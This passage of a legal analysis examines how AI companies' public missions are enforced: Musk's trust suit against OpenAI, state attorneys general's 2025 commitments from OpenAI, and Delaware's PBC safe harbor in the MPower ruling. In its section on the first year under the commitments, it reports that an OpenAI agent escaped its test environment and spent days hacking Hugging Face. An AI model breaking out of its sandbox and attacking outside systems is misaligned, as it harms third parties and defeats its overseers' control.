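Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She called it a "toss-up" whether the emails had created a trust, and a plaintiff usually has to show that they are likely to win to get such an order.

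Her comments on harm were more favorable to him. If there was a trust, she wrote, the public would suffer "significant and irreparable harm" when its money paid for a nonprofit's conversion. The public had contributed indirectly, through donors' tax deductions. Unlike the plaintiff in a typical shareholder suit, Musk did not have to show that the company had lost money or that its shares had fallen, because the diversion of charitable property was itself the harm. But a claim of this kind is about where the assets went, so the safety of OpenAI's models would not have affected its strength.

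In a footnote to the same order, Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk could sue as a donor who had created the trust, "given the modern trend in that direction", and refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. She did dismiss a separate claim that OpenAI's directors had engaged in self-dealing. The California statute on self-dealing lets a nonprofit's current members sue, and Musk and Zilis had both left. They had asked the attorney general to make them relators but had received no answer.

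Courthouse News reports that in another ruling that spring, the judge also threw out the racketeering claims and the claim that the emails amounted to an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. The fraud and charitable trust claims also went forward to an expedited trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*.

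OpenAI tried again to end the case before trial, and in January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers fully explained her view of standing. She relied on *Holt*, *L.B. Research* and the 2012 Restatement, and rejected several objections.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any interest in the money before OpenAI received it, because he had donated through a sponsoring charity and donor-advised funds. These funds are charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction first and recommend grants later. The judge held that Musk still had standing because he had recommended the grants to OpenAI and the funds had made them. Denying him standing, she wrote, would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

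OpenAI also argued that California's statute did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge applied it because OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in California, had built up its charitable assets there, and had allegedly committed the breach there. This part of the ruling could help future plaintiffs, since most leading AI companies operate in California, wherever they are incorporated.

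The last objection was that Musk's gifts had only supported OpenAI's general mission. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a condition can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does, as when someone gives money to a research hospital for medical research. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. The trial would have to settle whether he had, and his standing also depended on the answer, because without a trust he would have had nothing to enforce (Fortune, 2025).

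These rulings are the best support that donors to AI nonprofits have, but they are fairly weak precedent. Gonzalez Rogers is a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so her reading does not bind California's courts or other federal judges. Latsonas, writing seven months after the judge's last ruling on standing, still stated the traditional rule that donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their money.

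### The trial and the verdict

Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the trial began on April 27, 2026, Musk had narrowed his case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a claim that it had aided the breach. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, could reject its findings. It heard more than 20 witnesses over three weeks, including Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher. Gonzalez Rogers did not let him tell the jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction. She thought this would prejudice them, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

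The jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time before they could consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), the jury instructions gave a three-year limit for the charitable trust claim and a two-year limit for the unjust enrichment claim. Musk filed on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before August 5, 2021 that he had a claim. The cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim was August 5, 2022.

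| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary; Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary, with a cap on investors' profits |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and posts that OpenAI "is essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
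| **August 5, 2021** | **Cutoff for the charitable trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk argued that the 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him and that OpenAI betrayed its purpose only with the 2023 deal. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports his argument that the 2023 investment removed the profit caps. He also had some evidence that OpenAI had kept him in the dark. After creating the subsidiary, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there, and FindLaw's copy of the January order notes no sign that Altman had told him. But Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly raised Musk's September 2020 post that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, since a donor who thinks an outside company has captured his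 charity presumably suspects that something is wrong.

On May 18, 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed.

### What the verdict left open

The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. It also did not reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted with "unclean hands" by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Remedies also remained undecided. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing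 case against OpenAI*. Musk's damages expert, who had traced $134 billion of the company's value to Musk's donations, was an hour into testifying when the verdict arrived.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the result technical. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Savitt is partly right, because the jurors evidently did not believe Musk's account of when he learned of the problem. But they could have disbelieved it and still thought that OpenAI had broken its promises, so the verdict is poor evidence either way about whether OpenAI broke them.

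Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Many of his other claims were still pending, so Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers to allow an appeal on this part without waiting for the rest. News reports from that week mention the planned appeal but no filing. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal could be hard to win, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when someone should have known something is usually a question of fact. Even if Musk won, the likely result would be another trial, and the appeals court might never say whether a donor can sue.

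### Would a written restriction have helped?

A donor who sued in time and had a written restriction would have a much better case than Musk did. The judge thought whether a trust existed was a toss-up, largely because no document set out its terms. In *L.B. Research*, the terms of the gift named the research the professorship should support and said the gift would pass to another medical school if the university did not meet them. A donor with a signed agreement would also rely less on the "modern trend", because California's statute expressly lets people with a contractual interest in the assets sue.

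The wording of the gift's terms would matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in the injunction order that, under California law, judges prefer to treat a gift as a trust and will make a charity forfeit it only if the document expressly says so. If a gift were made "for safe AI that benefits everyone", a court would face much the same argument that Musk made. A term that bars the nonprofit from transferring research funded by the gift to a for-profit company is easier to enforce and makes it much clearer when a breach occurs. Such a term would not have saved Musk's own case if he had still waited until 2024 to sue, because OpenAI made that kind of transfer after creating its subsidiary in 2019.

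Even a well-drafted restriction of this kind covers only the gift. A court could order the charity to spend what remains of the money as the restriction requires or give it to another charity, but is much less likely to order the charity's for-profit subsidiary to delay a model. The $134 billion estimate was an attempt to extend a claim based on a $38 million gift to most of what OpenAI later became, and no court has ruled on whether the law allows that.

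There are also few donors left who could attach restrictions to their gifts. Anthropic raised its money from investors. The OpenAI Foundation hardly needs gifts, since its stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $200 billion by the time of the trial. Restrictions would be most useful at a new AI nonprofit that still depends on donors, before anyone knows whether its work will be valuable enough to fight over.

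### Time limits and a mission that erodes slowly

Time limits on lawsuits work reasonably well for a single event, such as a charity selling its building, but less well when a charity changes gradually. If Musk had sued in March 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, that investors' profits were capped, and that nobody had broken any promise. By 2024, it could answer that the events of 2019 had given him enough warning. A donor in this position has no obvious right time to sue. For example, it would be hard to say which of the six changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings should have prompted a donor to seek legal advice.

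California's discovery rule protects donors from secret changes, because the time limit for suing does not start until the donor knows, or has reason to know, that she has a claim. It gives little protection when the charity announces a change in a reassuring tone, which is roughly how Musk described his experience. In March 2019, for example, Altman told him that the new company's investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". Attentive donors also run out of time sooner, because they notice more.

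There are good reasons to limit how long a donor can wait to sue. Microsoft and others put billions of dollars into OpenAI between 2019 and 2024, and thousands of people took jobs there. Unwinding the structure after that would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. A donor who can wait can also see whether the charity becomes valuable before deciding whether to object. Savitt accused Musk of something similar, saying he had held back his claims to use against a competitor.

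The doctrine of *continuous accrual*, which California courts apply to some recurring obligations, might suit slow erosion better. Each new breach starts its own limitations period, so a plaintiff can sue over recent breaches even if it is too late to sue over early ones. It is unclear whether a court would extend the doctrine to a charity's duty to follow its purpose. If it did, a donor could have challenged the 2023 Microsoft deal by itself but could not have undone the earlier steps. At OpenAI, the most important step may have been the transfer of staff and research out of the nonprofit, which began in 2019.

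A donor who has doubts but doesn't want to sue can ask the charity to sign a *tolling agreement*, which pauses the time limit for suing while the two sides talk. If the charity refuses, the donor knows to see a lawyer soon.

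## What can state attorneys general enforce?

A state attorney general can sue a charity that strays from its purpose even if she never donated to it or lost anything. In California, she has ten years to bring most claims over charitable property, whereas Musk had three. Because a charity controls OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can challenge decisions there that almost nobody else outside the company could. In 2025, they used this power to change OpenAI's restructuring. They have no similar power over Anthropic because no charity controls it.

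### Where the power comes from

Charity law relies mainly on the attorney general because the people a charity serves are often too numerous or too loosely defined to protect their own interests in court. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

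California's attorney general relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the act gives him primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. It covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so it applies to OpenAI's Delaware nonprofit. It also covers "public benefit corporations", but in California that phrase means a type of nonprofit, not a for-profit PBC like Anthropic.

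An attorney general's office therefore gives her the right to sue, and, like Musk, she does not have to show that anyone was hurt or lost money. She still has to prove that the nonprofit's directors breached a duty. Courts give honest, informed nonprofit directors a good deal of leeway too, so an attorney general who merely thought a model release unwise would probably lose.

In April 2025, California's attorney general refused Musk's request to sue as a relator, on the state's authority, because the office did not see how his suit served the public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

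### How the states changed OpenAI's plan

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it would move assets out of the nonprofit (The Markup, 2025).

OpenAI published its proposal that December. A PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no control over the PBC, so the attorneys general could no longer have supervised the business through it. It adds that only shareholders could have sued if the PBC had grossly neglected the mission.

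Jennings and Bonta objected, and on May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Working out what "control" meant took until October. Jennings hired an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes like this and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*).

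The two officials had unusual leverage because half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank depended on the restructuring. A long lawsuit might have put that money at risk even if they had lost.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Jennings issued a conditional "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The main terms of the two documents largely match.

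| Subject | Commitment | Who could go to court over it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Attorneys general; the Foundation; possibly stockholders |
| Stopping a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds | Attorneys general; the Foundation, under a contract with the PBC |
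| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | Attorneys general; the Foundation |
| Board membership | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, stay off the PBC's board | Attorneys general |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' warning before agreeing to a change in the PBC's control, its mission or the Foundation's right to appoint directors | Attorneys general |
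| Reporting | The PBC publishes a progress report every year, and its senior staff meet the attorneys general quarterly | Attorneys general |

Several of these terms are weaker than they look. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the Foundation shares its power to remove directors with the PBC's shareholders, two-thirds of whom can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation owns 26% of the stock, removing a director without its support would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes, assuming votes are proportional to shares. That fraction would fall if new share sales diluted the Foundation's stake.

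OpenAI chooses what its annual report measures, as an ordinary PBC does with its benefit report, and the Grunin Center notes that no outside benchmark applies. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides which directors qualify.

The two states also treat OpenAI's Charter differently. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Delaware's terms require the PBC to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, but the California memorandum requires the PBC only to publish them. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

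### Would a court enforce the terms?

At least in California, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can probably enforce the memorandum with OpenAI. Its terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and it ends only if both sides agree in writing. It also provides for disputes to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which would be odd if it weren't binding. OpenAI could still argue that, because most of the terms are called "representations", breaking one only frees Bonta to object to the restructuring, which would be of little use now that the restructuring is complete.

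The only parties to the memorandum are Attorney General Bonta and the Foundation. An advocacy group that noticed a breach could write to Bonta, but it probably could not sue. The memorandum sets no penalties, so Bonta would have to seek an order to comply or use the breach as evidence that the Foundation's directors had neglected their charitable duties. Delaware made the commitments it secured a condition of not objecting, and Attorney General Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

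The terms on structure would be much easier to enforce than the terms on safety. A judge can count directors or check whether a notice arrived 21 days in advance. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That seems right in principle, but they would have to prove the committee's motive. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to record its reasons, and a September 2024 document that sets out its powers is not public.

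Suppose OpenAI were the company with the pathogen memo. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is entitled to any safety information the PBC's board receives, so he should see the memo if the directors do. If his committee then approved the release because a competitor had just launched a similar model, an attorney general would have a claim before anyone was hurt. But the 21-day notice covers changes to the company's structure, not model releases. Unless an employee told the attorney general about the memo, she might first hear of it at a quarterly meeting, weeks after the release.

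### The first year under the commitments

OpenAI met the deadline on board membership. On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, making him the second of its 11 directors without a seat on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine directors sit on both boards. The review also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund its safety committee properly, but none of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs contains that requirement.

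The review also raises conflicts of interest, a more traditional subject for a charity regulator. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo own shares. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. An attorney general could reasonably ask who approved the contract and whether the Foundation's directors examined it.

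A more serious test came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment through a software vulnerability and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, according to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states. California opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware served its own subpoena, Baker reported in November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

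A subpoena gathers evidence without committing either state to a legal theory. If the states choose charity law, the memorandum helps them, because the safety committee oversees both how OpenAI develops models and how it releases them. The Foundation could not easily argue that an accident during testing was outside its responsibility. But neither state appears to have sued under the 2025 commitments by early December 2026, so nobody knows how a judge would read them.

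### Why this route does not reach Anthropic

The PBC statute gives attorneys general no role in enforcing the balancing duty; Section 367 leaves enforcement to large stockholders. Jennings and Bonta can examine OpenAI Group's safety decisions only because the Foundation has power over those decisions and owes charitable duties when it exercises that power.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. If its board released the same dangerous model for the same commercial reasons, neither official could bring the charity claim that might work against OpenAI. The Grunin Center expects attorneys general to become more active as PBCs like Anthropic grow, but growth does not bring a for-profit company under their authority over charities. They would need another basis for a claim, such as consumer law or a state AI safety statute.

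An attorney general could argue that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is charitable, whatever its founders call it, because it is meant to serve humanity, and that it therefore falls under her supervision. This argument is speculative, and even if it succeeded, she would gain some authority over how the trustees elect directors but none over the directors' decisions about models.

OpenAI's nonprofit origins thus give the public an advantage that Anthropic's founders were never required to offer. The advantage was larger under the old structure, because the nonprofit managed the whole enterprise and the attorneys general could supervise all of it. Since 2025, they have been able to supervise less of the enterprise but have had more regular contact with the company.

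### Revoking a charter

Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation, including Anthropic, for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. She can act on her own initiative or at the request of a suitable private party. If the court agrees, it can appoint receivers or trustees to wind up the company's affairs.

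Delaware attorneys general have rarely used this power, and in the few reported cases judges have looked for a sustained course of fraud or serious lawbreaking. A single reckless release would almost certainly fall short, particularly if the PBC safe harbor protected the directors who approved it. A stronger case would involve a company that lied to regulators for years or, though this theory is untested, one that adopted the PBC form to attract staff and customers and never pursued its stated benefit.

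Winning revocation could also make things worse. Receivers generally sell a company's assets to pay its debts, and Anthropic's most valuable assets include its models. The buyer might be less careful, and the researchers would mostly go to competitors. The threat of revocation might still get a company to negotiate, but its lawyers would know that a judge would be reluctant to dissolve a business worth more than $1 trillion.

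### What holds attorneys general back

Attorneys general have small staffs for this work. Jennings needed outside lawyers and bankers to review one transaction, and monitoring a frontier AI company is continuous. The memorandum lets California charge the Foundation for experts, but only when they review changes that require 21 days' notice. The Grunin Center suspects that OpenAI's size and fame explain much of the scrutiny it received, and that a smaller company could drift from its mission without anyone noticing.

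State attorneys general are also politicians, and in most states voters elect them. A group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in Delaware's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general (Baker, 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*). A successor could leave the commitments in force but ask few questions at the quarterly meetings.

A state may also want the company's jobs and taxes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California, alongside safety, among the concessions he had won. The memorandum puts OpenAI's benefit to the state's economy at over $1 billion a year. An official who has publicly taken credit for keeping a company has some reason not to drive it away. OpenAI's promise gives way to the boards' legal duties, and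 the company can move its headquarters after 21 days' notice. Moving alone would not free OpenAI from California's charity law, which applies to any nonprofit with business or assets in the state.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that his committee had twice requested delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. But the Foundation has a reason to prefer speed, because it will receive more stock if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

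Unlike almost any other plaintiff, an attorney general can investigate while a model is still in testing, subpoena documents, and sue over a breach of charitable duty before the model hurts anyone. The 2025 negotiations produced a binding safety rule and did not depend on an accident having happened. No shareholder suit has achieved anything comparable.

### The consumer suits of 2026

Most state lawsuits against OpenAI do not concern its mission. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company separately in their own states' courts under consumer protection laws. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June.

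The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and preyed on teenagers, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, which cites lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them.

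These claims don't depend on a company having a public mission. A state has to show that the business deceived or mistreated consumers, so it could sue Anthropic on the same grounds as an ordinary corporation like Meta. Such suits can also change what a company does. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

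Consumer law, however, covers only part of the danger. A teenager harmed by ChatGPT is a consumer, but a hospital attacked by a hacker using an AI model may never have bought anything from the developer or relied on its promises. If OpenAI honestly described a model's risks and released it anyway, a state could not claim that it had deceived people, even though the risks would remain.

Some states are asking for orders that go well beyond how ChatGPT treats its users. Several of the October suits seek to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Wheatley's *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its most capable models while the state's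 case continues. A judge would want to know why misleading the users of one product justifies halting work on the next.

Fifteen attorneys general made a narrower request in August, after the Hugging Face attack. They asked OpenAI to stop only those tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it could run them safely. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers. Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of everyone there who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may only want witnesses, but employees who expect to be named could decide not to raise future concerns.

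## What must a shareholder prove once in court?

A shareholder who owns enough stock to sue over balancing must still prove that the directors breached their duty. This is hard because the PBC safe harbor protects almost any decision by well-informed directors who have no personal stake in it. Even if she overcomes the safe harbor, she is more likely to win a court order than damages.

In July 2026, Nathan Cook, a vice chancellor of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate cases, became the first judge to apply the safe harbor in a written decision. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), he dismissed a suit by stockholders who had complained only about money. No court has yet ruled on a complaint about the public benefit alone.

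### The PBC safe harbor, part by part

Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code applies to any decision "implicating the balance requirement", meaning one that affects the three interests a PBC's board must weigh. A director who makes such a decision has met her fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if:

- she was informed;
- she was disinterested;
- the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

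Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute. The shareholder must allege specific facts that make it reasonable to infer that the directors don't qualify for its protection, and the directors don't have to prove that they do. At this early stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, but a bare accusation that the board ignored the public isn't enough.

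The statute does not define "informed". Delaware's usual rule is that directors must learn all the important information reasonably available to them before they decide. How far they can fall short depends on the court's standard of review. Under the business judgment rule, the shareholder must show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness. A board might be grossly negligent if it approved a powerful model without asking whether anyone had tested it, but probably not if it read the test results and missed a serious weakness in them.

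Courts review a few kinds of decision, such as a sale of the company, more closely because such decisions can tempt even honest directors. Under this *enhanced scrutiny*, the shareholder only has to show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable.

A director is usually disinterested if she gains nothing from the decision that other stockholders don't, and under section 365(c), owning the company's stock rarely makes her interested. Founders and directors often hold a lot of stock, so few boards could use the safe harbor if stock ownership disqualified them. But at an AI company, the rule excludes what may be the strongest financial motive to rush. If a popular release raised Anthropic's stock price by 10%, Dario and Daniela Amodei would each gain about $2 billion.

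A director might still have a conflict if she owns a special class of stock that receives most of the price in a merger, because that stock would set her apart from other stockholders at any corporation. But Cook noted that a director does not have a conflict merely because an interested investor chose her for the board.

Cook treated the last condition as a test for *waste*, an old and very narrow ground for challenging a deal, although the wording could be read to cover a decision that is profitable but outrageous. For a shareholder to prove waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". A reckless model release would almost never meet this test, because customers pay for the model.

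That reading may not be final. The case concerned a loan, where it makes sense to compare what the company gave with what it got, and the plaintiffs did not argue the point. A shareholder challenging a dangerous release could argue that at a PBC, a person of sound judgment would also consider the danger to the public. The wording of section 365(b) allows this argument, but a judge used to treating the "sound judgment" phrase as a synonym for waste might not accept it.

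### Why damages are unlikely

An exculpation clause in a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who wants damages therefore usually tries to prove one of those two. Section 365(c) makes this much harder in a balancing case, because it does not count a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

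Suppose the directors of an AI company never asked about the risks of a new model, and none of them had a private stake in its release. At an ordinary corporation, a plaintiff could argue that directors who made no attempt to do their duty had acted in bad faith. Cook thought a similar argument about the duty to balance was conceivable, but noted that section 365(c) seemed to rule it out for directors without a conflict. The plaintiff would then have only a claim of carelessness, which an exculpation clause covers.

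Exculpation protects directors only from money damages, so the shareholder could still ask for an injunction or a *declaration*, a formal ruling that the directors breached their duty. But she can get neither if the safe harbor applies, because then there was no breach.

| What the facts show | Damages from the directors | Injunction or declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The directors met every condition of the safe harbor | No | No |
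| They had no conflict but were badly uninformed | No, if the charter has an exculpation clause | Possible |
| They had a personal stake in the decision | Possible | Possible |

Proving that a director or officer had a conflict of interest may not be enough. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state amended in 2025, protects many deals in which a director or officer has an interest. If disinterested directors knew the important facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court cannot block the deal or award damages against the interested director. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and others own shares, would be hard to challenge if the board approved it this way.

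The safe harbor can also protect other companies. A shareholder can sometimes sue an outsider who helped directors breach their duties, such as a cloud provider that pressed them to release a model early. But a decision within the safe harbor breaches no duty, so nobody can be liable for helping, as Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* explains. An exculpation clause doesn't protect outsiders this way, because the directors have still breached their duties even though they don't pay damages.

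A company that wants to make its mission more binding could use its charter to override the default and treat a failure to balance as bad faith. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), Gibson Dunn advises PBCs to check whether their charters already do this. A shareholder's lawyer should check too, since such a clause could make the directors personally liable.

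### MPower's rescue

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends international students money to study in the United States. It has made more than $600 million in loans, but in January 2025 it was short of cash. Its own lenders required it to have at least $17 million on hand by January 31, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling stock.

On January 30, the day before the deadline, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, proposed $20 million of new financing. They had already lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of the directors. In return for the new money, the funds wanted the right to convert their existing loans into stock at $2.04 a share, a price that later rose to $2.25. Investors had valued the stock at $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would give the two funds nearly 85% of MPower and cut everyone else's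 stake from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board accepted the outline of the deal but kept the right to look for a better one. It set up a *special committee* of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for financing that would dilute the other stockholders less. Other bidders had nine days to study MPower's records and make an offer. The plaintiffs later complained that Gordian had failed to approach obvious candidates, such as the student lenders Sallie Mae and SoFi, and had turned away a group of stockholders who offered to raise $20 million.

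MPower's lawyer and chief executive both recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a vote. By then, the new loan had grown to $28.1 million. The funds also got the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new borrowing and changes in management.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its duties and the funds of helping, and they asked for an injunction. The court refused to speed up the case. At a hearing in April 2026, the plaintiffs dropped the injunction request, which left them seeking damages from directors who had no conflict and were protected by an exculpation clause. Cook dismissed the case on July 29, 2026, and barred the plaintiffs from filing the same claims again.

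### What the court decided

The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision that requires directors selling control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because section 365(a) requires them to weigh other interests as well. A PBC's board can therefore reject the highest bidder if, for example, it thinks that bidder would abandon the mission. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that some lawyers call this a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that companies use against hostile takeovers.

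The plaintiffs then had to overcome the safe harbor. They admitted that they could not show gross negligence and that the committee's members were disinterested, but argued that the committee had done too little to find a better deal. Cook answered that this concerned only the stockholders' financial interests. A PBC's directors must inform themselves about all three interests, and the plaintiffs did not allege that the committee had failed to learn about the people MPower affects or about its public benefit. They did not claim waste either, and MPower had received cash it badly needed.

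The plaintiffs first argued in a later brief that the committee had not balanced anything. That was too late, and they had no specific facts to support it. Cook pointed out that they could have asked to inspect MPower's records before suing but chose not to. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to say what kind of company MPower was. The plaintiffs might have argued, for example, that MPower would lend to fewer students with investment funds in control of the board, and that the committee had never looked into this.

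The plaintiffs had originally sued over the price, not the balancing, but the safe harbor still defeated their suit because the committee's decision affected the three interests. An AI company's board could probably rely on the safe harbor in the same way against investors who complain about an acquisition or a large computing contract.

### What it left open

Cook did not decide whether enhanced scrutiny still applies when a PBC sells control. If a court applied what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, it might ask whether the directors balanced the three interests within a reasonable range. Shareholders would have a better chance under that standard than under the business judgment rule. The standard probably would not apply to releasing a model, because that is not a sale of control. It could matter if someone bought Anthropic, or if the OpenAI Foundation gave up control of OpenAI Group.

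A more pressing question for a plaintiff suing over safety is whether she must show that the directors were uninformed about all three interests or only one. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege that directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests". Morrison Foerster thinks this wording suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing they had considered any one of the three. If that is right, a complaint about the public benefit alone would nearly always fail, because almost every board considers shareholders' financial interests.

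It would be strange for a suit to fail only because the plaintiff left out the stockholders' financial interests. The court asks about three interests because directors have to weigh all three, and a board can't weigh a danger it doesn't know about. The MPower plaintiffs said nothing about the other two interests, so the court did not need to decide whether a plaintiff could cover those two and leave out the financial one. A cautious shareholder could avoid the problem by covering all three. If the directors never learned that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they also never learned how much an attack might cost the company in lawsuits and lost customers, so they were uninformed about the stockholders' financial interests too.

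The ruling is also fairly weak authority. The Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with it, and the plaintiffs had made unusually large concessions. Gibson Dunn points out that the passages on section 365(c), exculpation and section 144 were not necessary to the result, so they do not bind later courts. The firm expects a better-drafted complaint could be much harder to dismiss. Before this case, though, lawyers had no direct case law on PBCs, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

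### Investors sue over a delay

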